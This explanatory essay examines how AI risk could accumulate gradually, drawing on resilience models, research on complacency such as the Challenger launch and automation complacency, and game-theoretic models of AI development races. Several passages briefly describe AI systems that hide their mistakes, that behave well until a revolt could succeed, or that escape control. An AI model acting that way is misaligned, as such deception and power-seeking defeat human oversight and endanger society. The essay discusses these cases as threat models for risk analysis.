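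The banks' experience shows that resilience can disappear unnoticed, and that surviving small shocks is weak evidence that a system can survive a large one. But the banking system recovered from the 2008 crisis with government help, so its experience doesn't show that such a collapse would be permanent. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how vulnerable society is to AI, though nobody has worked out how to run them. Kasirzadeh suggests a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. Measuring society's vulnerability might also help people cooperate, because groups in laboratory games find it harder to avoid a threshold when they don't know where it is.

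Regulators who judge AI systems one at a time can miss the combined danger even if each judgment is accurate. Suppose a regulator considers 1,000 systems, each of which independently adds a 0.01% chance of disaster. The regulator might reasonably approve every one, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, a rule against policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm, leaves open whether it applies to each decision or to all of them together. A regulator who applies it to each decision may therefore approve a group of systems that the principle would forbid if applied to the whole group.

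*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to individual use of AI. A person's repeated conversations with an AI system may add up to harm even if no single conversation breaks a safety requirement. The paper argues that lower visibility doesn't make such harms less significant. This is true, but to establish that they are existential, someone still has to show how millions of individual harms would weaken the institutions people need to recover.

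### Can a decisive moment pass unnoticed?

Kasirzadeh treats the philosopher Toby Ord as a defender of the decisive view. In a passage she quotes, Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total, and says it must be "the decisive moment of human history".

"Decisive" could mean sudden, or it could mean settling the outcome. An essay for the research group Convergence Analysis collects other passages in which Ord clearly allows for slow catastrophes. With climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come much later. He also counts permanently giving up technological progress as a catastrophe, and compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nothing terrible happens that day, but the child's future may already be much worse. If "decisive" means settling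 the outcome, an accumulative process can include a decisive moment, so Ord and Kasirzadeh disagree less than the quotation suggests.

A small change to the model shows how people could miss such a moment. Suppose the society recovers 15% of its remaining resilience each year rather than a fixed amount, since a weaker society has less to spend on repairs. With one 12-point shock a year, it still returns to 100. But if one year brings two shocks, resilience falls to 76 and recovers only to 87.4. The next year's shock takes it down to 75.4, and the following year's to 74.7. The decline gradually speeds up, and after twenty years the society collapses, even though it has had only one shock a year since.

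The threshold in this version is 80, because 15% of 80 is 12, the number of points the next shock removes. The society crossed it in the year of the double shock, and a year later it was only 0.6 points worse off. Anyone looking for a catastrophe at the time would have seen an unusually bad year followed by a decent recovery.

But the double shock is decisive only if people can't speed up repairs. Raising the recovery rate from 15% to 16% immediately afterwards would have reversed the decline. Fifteen years later, reversing it would have required a rate above 25%. The decline becomes irreversible when the necessary repairs exceed what people can manage, and they may not know when that will happen either.

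In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives a more extreme example. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, even if people only discover later that its rule is permanent. She also notes that people who suspected this at the time could not be certain, because there might still be some chance that the dictatorship would end.

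One definition Greaves considers allows an existential catastrophe to happen gradually. It uses the expected value of the future, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their objective chances. If immediate extinction has a value of zero, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value falls by a large fraction over that period. Suppose it falls by 5% every year. No single year would count as a catastrophe, but more than half the value would be gone after 14 years and more than 90% after 45. Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% could reasonably count as a large fraction. This definition fits accumulative risk better than Ord's phrase does, although nobody can observe the objective chances it relies on.

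### Do societies recover from collapse?

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But societies recovered from most of that disruption. Global connections explain why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. The best reason to think a global collapse might be permanent is that there would be no unaffected neighbours to send food, equipment or people who know how to rebuild.

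Archaeologists can estimate how prehistoric populations rose and fell from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. They have measured 154 downturns in 16 regions over about 30,000 years. Half lasted 98 years or less, and only about a third involved a drop of more than 50%. In 86% of cases, activity was still below its earlier level when the downturn ended, and another downturn often began before it could recover fully.

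The interrupted recoveries fit Kasirzadeh's account, but another finding fits it less well. Populations that had downturns more often tended to withstand and recover from them better, perhaps because they learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on. In the resilience model, shocks only do damage, but small AI failures might also teach societies how to cope with larger ones. Farming and herding populations had more frequent downturns, so they may have been both more vulnerable and better practised at recovering.

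Coping with one problem can also make another worse. The Norse settlers of Greenland relied more heavily on seafood, which protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed to the long-term cooling of the North Atlantic.

These results come from regional populations that didn't depend on electricity or worldwide supply chains. They measure human activity and provide little evidence about whether laws, knowledge or political freedom survived. The record also couldn't include a global collapse without recovery, because there would be no archaeologists to study it. Still, the evidence makes permanent collapse look much less likely than a severe collapse followed by decades or centuries of rebuilding.

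That could change if something prevented people from rebuilding. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems that seek influence prepare for their position after a collapse, and in Greaves's, a dictatorship uses AI to stay in power. Many smaller harms might create the opportunity for either, and the loss of control would then last even after society recovered.

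## Why might people become complacent about a danger that grows slowly?

Small harms can add up to a collapse only if society repairs them too slowly, and people are unlikely to repair damage they have stopped noticing. Complacency means having less concern or preparation than the evidence warrants. It can start when people's idea of what is normal changes along with the danger. It can also come from poor reasoning about a long run without accidents. In organisations, it can become part of the routine, so that even careful people who follow the rules accept more and more risk.

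Real frogs don't behave like the one in the usual illustration of complacency about slow dangers, which jumps out of boiling water but stays in a pot that heats up slowly. In a 2018 experiment in São Paulo, researchers warmed 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container at various speeds. All 15 left, at an average body temperature of about 36°C, and the speed of heating made no difference. The best evidence on whether people behave like the frog in the story comes from research on climate change.

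### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how long people keep remarking on unusual weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county mentioned weather each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. Using a statistical model that allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, they estimated how temperatures over the previous 15 years affected what people posted.

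Unusual cold in cold places made people post more about the weather at first. Once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. Hot, humid weather became unremarkable even sooner, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

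People stopped talking about extreme temperatures even though the temperatures still made them unhappy. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. This is evidence against the explanation that people had adapted, perhaps by buying better heating, so the cold no longer bothered them.

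A moving baseline can hide a trend. Suppose a town warms by 0.04°C a year and its residents compare each year's weather with the weather four years earlier. On average, each year will seem 0.16°C warmer than normal, whether the warming has lasted a decade or a century. That difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a high-emissions projection for this century, 26% of years still seemed cooler than normal.

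The moving baseline hides the warming only because the climate changes slowly compared with people's expectations. If an AI ability doubles every year, people who compare it with systems from four years earlier will find it 16 times greater, and the absolute gap will keep growing. People may get used to AI faster than to weather, but the Twitter data can't show whether they do. Moving baselines seem more likely to hide AI's slow social effects, such as a gradual rise in the share of business decisions that people leave to it.

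Posts about the weather also measure what people talk about, rather than what they fear or how they vote. Moore and colleagues say that the connection between such posts and belief in climate change or support for climate policy is not straightforward. They add that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires than to temperatures.

### The same trend in two kinds of graph

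People may also overlook a gradual change because of how the data is presented. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 799 Americans were told about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. Each temperature graph was paired with a lake graph that had an equally strong trend. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in July 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*.

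On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the temperatures rated the effect of climate change on the town at 6.6 on average, and those who saw the lake data rated it at 7.5. The lake group also thought the town's temperature had changed more, rating the change at 7.3 compared with the other group's 6.6, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. In a repeat with data from five real lakes, the temperature group rated the effect of climate change at 6.7 and the lake group rated it at 7.8.

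A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. When asked, 56% of the temperature group and 73% of the lake group said the data contained a point of sudden change, although both graphs came from steady trends. A lake graph shows a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones, which looks like a break, while the scatter from year to year in a temperature graph hides any such pattern. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect sudden changes had the same tendency.

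Liu and colleagues relabelled the lake graphs "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" to check whether losing a skating lake is simply sadder than seeing a higher temperature. The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but little when it was obvious.

These results don't show that people ignore gradual trends, because an average of 6.6 out of 10 is far from indifference and the participants saw eighty years of data at once instead of living through them. The yes-or-no graph also raises concern partly by giving a false impression of sudden change. Similarly, a headline about the first AI system to pass some difficult exam may attract more attention than a steadily rising score, but it may also convince readers that progress has jumped when it has followed the earlier trend.

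### What a quiet record proves

Someone who remembers the past perfectly can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a new technology is dangerous. They develop it in ten steps, each more powerful than the last, and nothing goes wrong. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to stay quiet for ten steps. Call that probability *q*, and assume that a safe technology always stays quiet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

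chance that it is dangerous = (0.5 × *q*) / (0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × 1) = *q* / (*q* + 1)

| How a dangerous technology would behave | Chance of ten quiet steps (*q*) | Estimate of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It shows itself with a 10% chance at each step | 35% | 26% |
| It has a 10% chance of showing itself at the first step, and the chance halves at every later step | 81% | 45% |
| It shows itself only past a threshold that nobody has reached | 100% | 50% |

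The same ten quiet steps can cut the estimate almost in half or leave it unchanged. The first row fits ordinary faults, such as false statements in an AI system's answers, because more use gives people more chances to find them. The second row is closer to Carlsmith's worry that more capable systems will get better at predicting what people notice. The third row fits Christiano's influence-seeking systems, because they behave well for as long as society could recover from a revolt.

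In practice, the engineers may not know which row applies. Suppose they start with a 25% chance of a danger like the one in the first row, a 25% chance of one that appears only past a threshold, and a 50% chance that the technology is safe. Ten quiet steps lower the total chance of danger from 50% to about 40%. A hundred lower it to 33%, and further quiet steps won't lower it any more, because almost all the remaining danger is the threshold kind, which the engineers can't detect through ordinary experience.

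Some people make the opposite mistake and treat every year without harm as irrelevant. If no amount of safe experience can weaken a belief in danger, that belief needs other support. Anyone who claims that the danger lies past a threshold should be able to say roughly what the threshold is and why no warning signs would appear before it.

Small risks also add up when people take them repeatedly, as when a regulator approves many AI systems one at a time. If each of twenty approvals carries an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33%.

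People would learn little about the risk of each step from surviving all twenty. Suppose a manager initially thought that a risk of 2% per step and a risk of 0.2% were equally likely. The chance of getting through twenty steps is 67% in the first case and 96% in the second, so a perfect record lowers the probability of the higher risk only from 50% to 41%. Unlike one large leap, twenty small steps give people twenty opportunities to stop, but these help only if someone tracks the total risk.

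### Habit at NASA

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how people at NASA persuaded themselves to accept a growing risk and launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but engineers found damage on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than this one had and still seal the joint, and they noted that a second ring sat behind it. So they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with more damage, but the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis.

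On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The engineers had incomplete data about the effect of cold, and after years of official findings that O-ring damage was acceptable, they had to show why this launch was different.

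Vaughan called the process the "normalization of deviance", in which a departure from what the design allows becomes acceptable and then becomes the standard for judging the next departure. Pressure to launch mattered, but people mostly followed the rules and recorded the problems. She rejected the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to meet a schedule. The case differs from the weather study because nobody at NASA had forgotten the earlier damage.

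An AI company could become complacent by comparing each new model only with the last one. Its testers might find that a model occasionally hides its mistakes, and reasonably decide that the model is too weak for this to do harm. If the next model hides its mistakes slightly more often, they may accept that too, because the company released the last model without trouble. To prevent this, the company could decide in advance what would stop a release, and compare each model with that standard.

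Vaughan's study can't show how often normalised deviance ends badly, because she chose a case that had ended in disaster. Organisations also relax standards that really were too strict, but people rarely write books about those cases because no disaster follows.

### Watching a machine that usually works

A related problem, automation complacency, occurs when individuals monitor an automated system less closely than they should because it usually works. In a 1993 flight simulation study by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants controlled an aircraft and its fuel by hand while an automated system looked after the engines. They caught about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low.

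Modern AI may have a similar effect on office work. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. The survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and it can't show that trust caused them to think less, because they may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought.

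Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

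Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, from 2026, is harder to interpret. New users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be better supervision.

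Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, but it becomes dangerous if people also give the system more important work. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, and each mistake costs $1,000, so the expected loss is $10 per task. A better version makes a mistake in only 0.1% of tasks, but the company now trusts it with contracts on which a mistake costs $20,000. The expected loss has doubled to $20 per task, but a supervisor who judges the system only by how often it fails will relax.

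### Why there may be no fire alarm

People who notice a danger may still do nothing because nobody else seems worried. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% responded when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted, so they all saw only calm people.

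Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for walking out. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, would have no such alarm. There would be many warning signs, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

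He supports this with examples of inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If leading experts can be this wrong, people who know less about the field will probably foresee even less. However, these examples are hand-picked, and plenty of people have also predicted breakthroughs that took much longer than they expected.

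A survey of AI researchers gave Yudkowsky another reason to distrust expert forecasts. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Those asked a similar question about fully automating every occupation gave 121 years. A reader commenting on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several particular occupations and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent, which would make the gap less damning.

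Yudkowsky also doubts that people waiting for a clear sign would respond well if one came. His "law of continued failure" holds that a society that makes many serious mistakes at once will not suddenly become competent after the next shock. Another reader pointed out that children practise leaving the building when an alarm rings. People could similarly create something like an alarm for AI by choosing a milestone in advance, agreeing what they would do when it came, and rehearsing that response. The milestone could be somewhat arbitrary, as long as everyone had prepared for it.

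Much of Yudkowsky's prediction has come true so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI has passed many tests once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go and creating art, without convincing most people that AGI was close. It suggests that an event such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if enough people agreed on its meaning. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but no such agreement followed. In late 2026, Zvi and Naam still disagreed widely about how fast AI was improving.

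Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting what people would feel able to say. He expected prestigious heads of AI laboratories to go on dismissing talk of total destruction until the end. But in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Researchers could now discuss the risk in public without seeming eccentric, even though they still disagreed about how large or how close it was. Yudkowsky also set a very high standard by requiring a sign that everyone recognises. Societies often act while a minority still disagrees, so they can still respond usefully without such a sign.

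### When calm is justified

Genetic engineering is a good example of justified calm. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1976 the United States introduced strict guidelines. It relaxed them over the following years as laboratories worked without the feared accidents and experiments designed to look for the hazards found little. The biologists grew more confident partly because of tests that could have revealed a danger, and such tests make a lack of accidents much stronger evidence of safety.

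Too much alarm can also do harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and that most of the cost to society came from deaths caused by air pollution. Overreacting to AI could similarly delay useful medicines or lead people to adopt something worse. It could also make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

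Polls suggest that the public has not become indifferent to AI. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. A YouGov poll in 2025 found that 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. Concern varies by country. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%.

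The rise in concern from 2021 to 2025 counts against a simple boiling-frog account, since people became more worried as AI spread through ordinary life. But the Pew question covers everything from fake videos to lost jobs, and people can tell a pollster they are worried without doing anything about it. Organisations can also stay complacent while the public worries, because a company's routines do not automatically change when voters become anxious. Polls may still help with the problem that Latané and Darley found, since the students in the smoky room might have acted sooner if someone had told them how worried the others were.

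## Why do rivals keep going when they all see the danger?

A developer can take a danger seriously, mean no harm, and still keep going. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

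### One race at two levels of risk

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses illustrative numbers to describe a race between two developers. Each chooses between caution, which means not building a superintelligence yet, and speed, which means building one as soon as possible. If neither builds one, both score 0. If one developer builds a safe superintelligence first, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If the first to build one loses control of it, both lose 900. When both choose speed, each has an even chance of being first.

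If the chance of losing control is 5%, a developer that speeds ahead alone has an expected score of 95% × 100 − 5% × 900 = 50. The other scores are calculated the same way, and A's score comes first in each pair.

| 5% risk | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A is fast** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

If B is cautious, A gets 50 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. If B goes fast, A gets −45 by going fast and −140 by being cautious. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both go fast and get −45 when they would each have got 0 if both had been cautious. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by going fast even when it is certain that B will be cautious.

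Now suppose the chance of losing control is 20%.

| 20% risk | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **A is fast** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

A now loses 100 by speeding ahead alone, so A prefers caution if B is cautious. But if B is fast, A still prefers speed, because B's system threatens A either way and racing gives A a chance of winning. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. If both developers are cautious, or both are fast, neither has a reason to change course alone.

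At a 20% risk, A should choose caution if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to do the same. If each developer thinks the other is only 40% likely to choose caution, both will race, even though both know they would be better off if they both stopped.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unenforced promise does little because each developer gains by breaking it, so someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a developer that speeds ahead. In the stag hunt, each developer wants to keep its promise as long as the others do, so they mainly need assurance about each other, which inspections or a record of kept promises could provide.

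Under these assumptions, the race changes from one game to the other when the risk passes this threshold:

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from disaster)

Here the threshold is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. It would be 50% if disaster were as bad as winning is good, and 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams can choose intermediate levels of caution. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

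A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

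In an example with µ = 1.5, two fully hostile teams both start with a safety level of 0.75, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. (A team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is.) If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 0.75 on average, so the team gains 0.005. But it was already going to win half the time, and each of those wins is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

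If both teams started from total safety, the same small cut would benefit a team more than it harmed it. Both would therefore keep cutting until their safety level reached 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. Neither would gain anything in return, since each would still win half the time, as it would if both had stayed completely safe.

When no team knows any capabilities, the general result for *n* teams is:

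safety = µ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues derived other formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
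| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Less hostility lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With µ = 10 and full hostility, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

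Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by its hostility, *e*. A fully hostile team that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If it didn't know how close its rival was, it would have less reason to cut safety so far.

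These results depend on several assumptions. Cutting precautions always makes a team faster, and only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody builds a second system. All the teams agree about the risk. Perhaps most importantly, they choose their safety levels once, so they can't notice a rival cutting corners and respond.

### What changes when rivals can respond

In a slow takeoff, developers would choose many times whether to skip precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which teams sell products along the way and share the market in proportion to their speed. A team caught skipping precautions earns nothing that round. Suppose two safe teams would earn 50 each. If one skips precautions and becomes 1.5 times as fast, it earns 60 if it isn't caught. This raises its expected income only if its chance of being caught is below one in six, since five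 sixths of 60 is 50. At a higher risk, the team may still skip precautions if it expects a large enough prize at the end, but the prize matters less when the race is long and the income along the way is large.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two profit-seeking companies change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk until the leading company gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping level with safety research.

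Their choice depends on how strongly profits respond to progress. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. In the simplest version, the disaster rate doesn't depend on how far ahead of safety research the leader is. This rate has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

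- Below 0.5, both companies race.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can be stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not, because even a company with a racing rival gains by slowing down for a while.

Faster safety research helps by lowering both cutoffs. If *g* rises to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. At a disaster rate of 0.6, either outcome was possible before, but now the all-out race is ruled out.

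Below the lower cutoff, the companies don't face a dilemma, because both earn more by racing than by pacing. The only disaster losses in the model are the companies' own profits, so the conflict is between the companies and everyone else, and assurance between companies would not resolve it.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can improve its internal models for months before releasing one can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the delay before rivals react. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about a close rival increases the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to one another. When companies can respond, each has less to gain from speeding up because its rival soon speeds up too.

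Rivals may keep racing even with good information if they don't trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies that each suspect the other of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster even if both are willing to stop. At moderate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring can then backfire at first, because a company that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

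Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses gives up some speed to remove the risk. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building a superintelligence would require. Their formulas imply that both states race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

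A state that is ahead may pause while its rival races, because the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard needs the extra speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour in people. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The experiment can't show how a government would behave with far more at stake, but it suggests that defending a narrow lead is dangerous.

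The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% figure is a rough reading of expert surveys. In their model, a "pause" still ends with one state building a superintelligence safely, so the results fit a delay better than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that governments are not single decision-makers. A president facing an election in two years may prefer a policy that is worse for the country over twenty years.

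### Is AI development really a race?

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that comparing AI development to an arms race is misleading. She imagines a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far side. Anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone, including themselves, so the best choice for each person may be to walk carefully even if somebody else runs. On this view, a developer that expects its own system to harm it has reason to stop even if its rivals continue.

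At a 20% risk, the payoffs favor continuing over stopping alone only because they assume that a second developer adds no danger. If both developers finish their systems and each system has an independent 20% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one disaster is 36%, and the payoff when both choose speed falls from −180 to −324. A developer facing a fast rival would then do better to stop and take −260. At a 5% risk, the same change lowers the payoff only from −45 to about −88, which is still better than the −140 from stopping alone. Grace's argument therefore works for a developer that thinks its own system would add substantially to the danger. In the discussion under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post's author accepts that caution can become the best choice for each side alone if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

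One reply to Grace is that rivals may not share her estimate of the risk. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B chooses speed whatever A does. A knows this, so it races too, because racing gives it −180 instead of −260. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Persuading most developers that AI is dangerous may therefore achieve little while one capable developer remains unconvinced.

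National security gives governments another reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China was "fanciful", because a country that fell months behind could stay behind permanently. Hunter Ash, quoted in the same forum post, argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, but a country that lost the race to build a well-aligned superintelligence could not retaliate. He thinks the case for restraint fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

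The post's answer to Ash is correct: the 10% threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the worse losing is, the more the developers need to trust each other. Suppose the harm from losing to a safe rival is 500 instead of 100, perhaps because the rival is a hostile state. At a 20% risk the game is still a stag hunt, but A should now choose caution only if it thinks B is at least 71% likely to do the same, up from 44%. Ash's worry therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, but not impossible. A reader raised a separate problem, that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning enough to accept a much higher risk.

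Commercial pressure can keep companies racing to build AGI even when they expect to be worse off for it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a certain number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the technology.

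A slower takeoff gives AI developers more time to reach an agreement, but it may also increase the number of developers who have to accept it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a sympathetic reconstruction of OpenAI's strategy, accepts that a slow takeoff probably involves more actors than one in which a single laboratory jumps ahead. It argues that coordination is easiest while only a handful of laboratories lead the field, since new ones may be less cautious or based in rival countries.

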